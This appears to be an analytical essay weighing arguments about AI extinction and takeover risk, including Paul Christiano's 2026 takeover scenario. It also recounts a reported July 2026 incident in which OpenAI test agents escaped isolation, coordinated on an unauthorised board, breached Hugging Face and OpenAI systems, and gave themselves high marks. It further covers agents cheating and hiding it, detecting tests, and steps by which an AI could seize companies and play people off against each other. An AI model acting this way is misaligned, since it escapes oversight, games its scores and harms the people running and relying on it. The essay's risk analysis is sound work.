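Xing doesn't mind people appealing to an unfathomable superintelligence in conversation, or perhaps in a debate, but for legislation he wants a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences. Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar made a similar complaint in their 2025 preprint on military cyber agents. They wrote that researchers mostly describe loss of control in "comparatively vague and a priori terms", which shows that a disaster is conceivable but not what to do about it. They also feared that governments presented with many guesses multiplied together might decide to wait for clearer signs.

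How much evidence an official needs depends on the measure. One link in the chain can justify requiring laboratories to screen orders for dangerous DNA, and screening is useful even if the only attackers are human. A ban on training more capable models has far greater downsides and helps mainly if much of the argument is right. Xing's demand is therefore reasonable for the ban but excessive for screening. No one could meet it for the last link, because direct evidence that AI can kill everyone would come too late for a legislature to act on.

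Dubber and Lazar show one way to be more useful. Their preprint concentrates on a single danger, autonomous AI weapons that attack computer networks, and proposes measures against it, such as keeping essential services able to run without computers. Measures this specific may do nothing about other routes to catastrophe. Larsen and Soares described several routes in their answers to CNN but didn't say which safeguard would block which one, information an official could have used.

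### Whether anything could prove the claim wrong

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that the prediction can't be falsified. She said scientific claims have to be open to disproof "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". CNN contrasted the prediction with Musk's promise to put people on Mars in five to seven years, which anyone can assess by asking whether his company has a working vehicle or a lander.

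Hubinger's estimate does have a date and may be reasonable, but humanity's survival past that date would be only weak evidence against it. If humanity is still here in 2036, someone who gave extinction a 10% chance will have seen an outcome they thought 90% likely, and a sceptic who gave it 0.1% will have seen one they thought 99.9% likely. A listener who began by thinking the two views equally likely would still give Hubinger's a 47% chance.

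Claims about the intermediate steps are easier to check. In November, Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies didn't slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Consider a listener evenly divided between Christiano's view and that of a sceptic who gives it 1%. If companies carry on at full speed, the listener should end up giving Christiano's view about 40% if no superintelligence arrives in that year, and about 97% if it does. But if companies do slow down, the forecast doesn't apply, and the listener learns nothing from it. Many warnings are conditional in this way. Larsen, for example, told CNN that superintelligence was going to happen "unless we take deliberate steps to stop it".

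Khlaaf's objection is much more damaging to Soares, who treats the details of extinction as irrelevant. He thinks an AI that could improve itself without human help would invent methods that humans can't imagine, which is close to Yudkowsky's claim that we can predict the outcome but not the route. If so, refuting a particular method is only weak evidence against his view, and Soares needs to name something else that would change his mind. He could, for example, predict what capable systems will do when they have a chance to interfere with their own supervision.

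An absolute denial is also hard to test. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira debated Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host who put the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". Shapira asked whether an incident far more shocking than any so far might change his mind. Narayanan said he expected far crazier things to happen but still ruled out the death of all humans. Under the rules of probability, no evidence can raise an estimate of exactly zero, so his view is at least as hard to test as Soares's.

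There is no standard method for choosing a number between these extremes. Scribner reports estimates as high as 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gives 10–20%, but says that anyone who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". That is a good reason not to treat Hubinger's 10% as a measurement, but it doesn't make the true risk small.

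### Isolated weapons and missing expertise

Khlaaf also disputed that AI could seize nuclear weapons. She said nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet and engineers build them to a much stricter standard than ordinary software. Even with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, somebody had to bring it in on a USB drive.

Stuxnet only partly supports her point, because the worm did get in. It shows that when a system is isolated, an attacker may have to deceive or recruit a person instead of hacking in directly, and Larsen thinks AI could do that. But Stuxnet damaged equipment, which is much easier than gaining control of a weapon and launching it. RAND's team also thought that current safeguards ruled out a break-in, and doubted that even launching every warhead would kill everyone. CNN's article assumes that nuclear weapons could end all human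 life, so it makes this route look more plausible than it is.

Soares replied that he was worried about an AI that could "start from almost nothing and wind up with its own nukes", or with something more advanced, rather than one that took humanity's weapons. He thereby concedes Khlaaf's point about existing weapons and gives the AI a harder task. To build a nuclear weapon from nothing, a system would need uranium or plutonium, a lot of specialised industry and years in which no government interfered. Xing's objections about supplies and law enforcement apply to all of that. Soares may be right that a superintelligence could do it, but his example can't convince someone who doubts that it could.

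Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar who sits on the Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said that few people in AI know anything about nuclear weapons or even worry about them. He accepts that AI amplifies some of the risks of nuclear war, but thinks the physical danger still comes from the weapons. He also explains the predictions by the psychology of programmers, who feel that they have brought dead matter to life and, after doing something nobody has done before, find it easy to expect limitless progress.

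Someone can feel that excitement and still be right about AI. Lin's remark about expertise is more useful, because the AI experts best placed to judge a story's first half are often poorly placed to judge its ending. A nuclear specialist may know exactly how a command system works but have little idea what AI will be able to do in three years. AI experts and nuclear specialists would have to write the scenario together. Lin's view also suggests a more believable nuclear route than a break-in, in which AI makes a crisis worse and people launch the missiles themselves.

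### Intelligence and power

A listener may accept that an AI system will be far cleverer than anyone alive and still doubt that it could do much, since many brilliant people have no influence even over their own town council. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, separates intelligence from power in this way, as do the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*.

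Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. Humans have a great deal of it, more because of their tools and institutions than their brains, and they can decide how much to give a machine. The essay compares AI to electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked because companies had to reorganise around it. On this view, people have time to limit what AI systems can reach, monitor them and set up ways to cut them off. A dangerous system would need more than intelligence to get past all of these safeguards.

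Part of this disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it in 2007 as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By that definition, a system that couldn't get anything done in the physical world wouldn't be a superintelligence. But a sceptic who accepts this definition can still ask whether companies could produce a superintelligence in a data centre, where it would never have had to run a factory or face an army.

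The better answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people may hand over the power voluntarily, as managers do in Critch's story about automated companies. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a lecture at Harvard in the autumn of 2026, makes much the same argument. People give the AI systems power as they would a new chief executive, so the systems never need to outwit anyone.

This also weakens podcast host Prakash Narayanan's argument for zero. He thinks AI is a multiplayer game in which somebody has to pay for each data centre and no single system can take control of the future. Competition might well stop one AI system from defeating all the others, but in the Hyperdimensional essay, competition removes humans from power. The essay leaves open what happens to people afterwards, and they might even do very well, so it describes a loss of power rather than extinction.

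The speed at which companies reorganise also matters. If they take 30 years, as factories did with electricity, governments will have many chances to set limits. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest on this point, and a few years of data on how fast companies remove people from important decisions would test it better than another thought experiment.

### Christiano's scenario

Christiano had once explained why so few people write concrete accounts of an AI catastrophe. In November 2026 he gave one himself, over three nights of the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He had been head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking for himself.

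In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", as humans do now. He says an American president would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die during the takeover, or soon after it if they couldn't keep their surroundings habitable, but he doesn't claim that everyone would.

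The scenario starts with training, which rewards AI systems for high scores. Some learn to cheat, and to hide the cheating when developers punish it. A more capable system might then see human supervisors as the main obstacle to its scores. It could take control of one company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies, recruit human allies and keep growing until it had displaced humanity, according to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026). BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) adds that the board member expects future systems to be able to run manipulation campaigns, create new weapons and commandeer robots.

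Christiano also considered how people would respond, as Kahn would have wanted. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his answer to those who would simply shut the systems down, which is that an AI could play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government took drastic action, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the problem was AI itself or the government or a technology company abusing it. He also worries that the United States might decide its systems were unsafe only after a rival country had obtained the technology, and then be afraid to stop.

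This answers several of the September objections better than Soares and Larsen did. The system gets its power from a company that already has money, staff and computers, so in the early steps nobody has to assemble a virus or break into a missile base. Xing's objections apply again once weapons and robots are involved, but by then the system would have many people working for it.

The weakest step is the snowball. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, guesses that many people don't believe it and calls it a key crux. He lists several ways the scenario could fail. The system might get its high score and have no interest in controlling anything else. It might decide that going further was too risky, or people might notice in time to repair the damage. A sceptic could also add that a company is a legal arrangement as well as a set of computers, so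 a bank can freeze its accounts and a court can replace its directors. A second company would also be on its guard after the first one fell.

Christiano says that no one could calculate his probabilities from a model or a set of similar events. El Diario de Sonora reports that he compared the likelihood of a takeover to a coin toss. In the lecture, he applies that comparison only to a case where companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and he hopes the real figure is much lower. He told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and he put the chance of superintelligence in that time at one in three. Assuming that a takeover would require superintelligence, these figures imply about a 30% chance of a takeover if it arrives.

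He also told the audience that for most of them, the most likely cause of death was an AI accident. Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in Canada. For an AI accident to be more likely than cancer, its probability has to be above 20%, because at 20% cancer would cause a quarter of the remaining 80% of deaths, which is also 20%. If a takeover would kill about half of humanity, as Redwood Research guesses, the chance of a takeover in the audience's lifetime would have to be above 40%. That is not far below his figure for the fastest and most careless development, so the remark is hard to reconcile with his hope that the real figure is much lower.

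### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Christiano's argument relies heavily on an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on computer security in what it thought was an isolated environment. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI didn't work out until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible.

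METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. The agents also reached a computer cluster inside OpenAI, and Christiano says they took control of part of the company's internal systems and began giving themselves high marks.

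LBC's *They're gambling with our lives* (2026) describes a Reuters report of an earlier incident, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a volunteer-edited German website and used it to cheat in tests. The Hugging Face breach is the best documented of these incidents, and the table compares it with the usual chain from a misaligned system to extinction.

| Link in the chain | In the Hugging Face breach |
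|---|---|
| Acts outside a test | Yes |
| Coordinates with other AI systems | Yes, in the hundreds |
| Reaches real systems | Yes, at Hugging Face and inside OpenAI |
| Hides its actions from people | Partly; the agents tried, and investigators later studied their messages |
| Treats people as obstacles and seeks lasting control | No |
| Survives a determined attempt to stop it | No |
| Gains wealth and human allies | No |
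| Controls weapons, factories or laboratories | No |
| Kills people | No |

Listeners used to find the first three links the most like science fiction, and Christiano said that he would have agreed with them a year earlier. The claim that AI systems would never leave a test or work together without instructions is now false. Scribner lists hiding actions, evading oversight and reaching real-world systems among the things AI would have to get much better at before it could threaten humanity. The breach showed some ability at all three. He cites the *International AI Safety Report* for the view that today's systems can't cause a loss of control, but that report came out months before the breach.

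In their introduction to the lectures, Christiano and Wiblin say the breach followed "almost the same arc" as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. These are large exceptions. The breach showed that the agents could break into systems and were willing to cheat, but it was not an attempt to seize power.

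Christiano replies by imagining the same failure with the systems of 2028. A much more capable system that cares about its score would do better if everything its supervisors relied on had been compromised, or if fewer people were paying attention. This is a good reason to worry about the next link and not to assume that better systems will cheat only in small ways. But it still depends on a guess about motive, because nobody knows whether a system that can give itself a perfect score would then stop, or would go on to secure its position against anyone who might take that score away.

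The later links also involve a kind of opposition the agents never faced. For several days, nobody at OpenAI knew the company was fighting them. Success against people who aren't looking for them is weak evidence that agents could succeed against governments that are. Amodei warned in September that a swarm of agents might within months be able to take over the internet and cause billions of dollars of damage. Even that damage would be about a thousandth of the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and some experts thought his warning far-fetched.

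Early incidents can make the later links less likely, because people react to them. Coxon called the breach a warning shot and thought it made informal deals between American companies to slow down easier to imagine, although he didn't expect them to prevent a global race. If companies respond by isolating their tests properly, the breach will have made a catastrophe less likely, even though it also made the argument that one will happen more believable. If they patch only the hole these agents used, the next group of agents may be better at hiding. How the breach should change our estimate of the risk therefore depends on what the companies do next as well as on what the agents did.

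The breach doesn't settle one of the best cruxes from the 2023 study of sceptics and concerned forecasters, because the agents didn't show that they could keep themselves running outside the laboratory. But it involved unauthorised action in the real world, which the sceptics had said would sway them more than theory. Asking the same people for new estimates would show whether the breach has swayed them.

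Researchers could also look for the missing motive directly by letting a system gain control of its own scoring in a closed simulation. If it then tried to keep its supervisors from discovering and reversing the change, that would be evidence for the next link in Christiano's argument. Stopping there would be weaker evidence against that link, because AI systems can now recognise that they are in a test and change their behaviour accordingly, as Christiano told his audience in Toronto.
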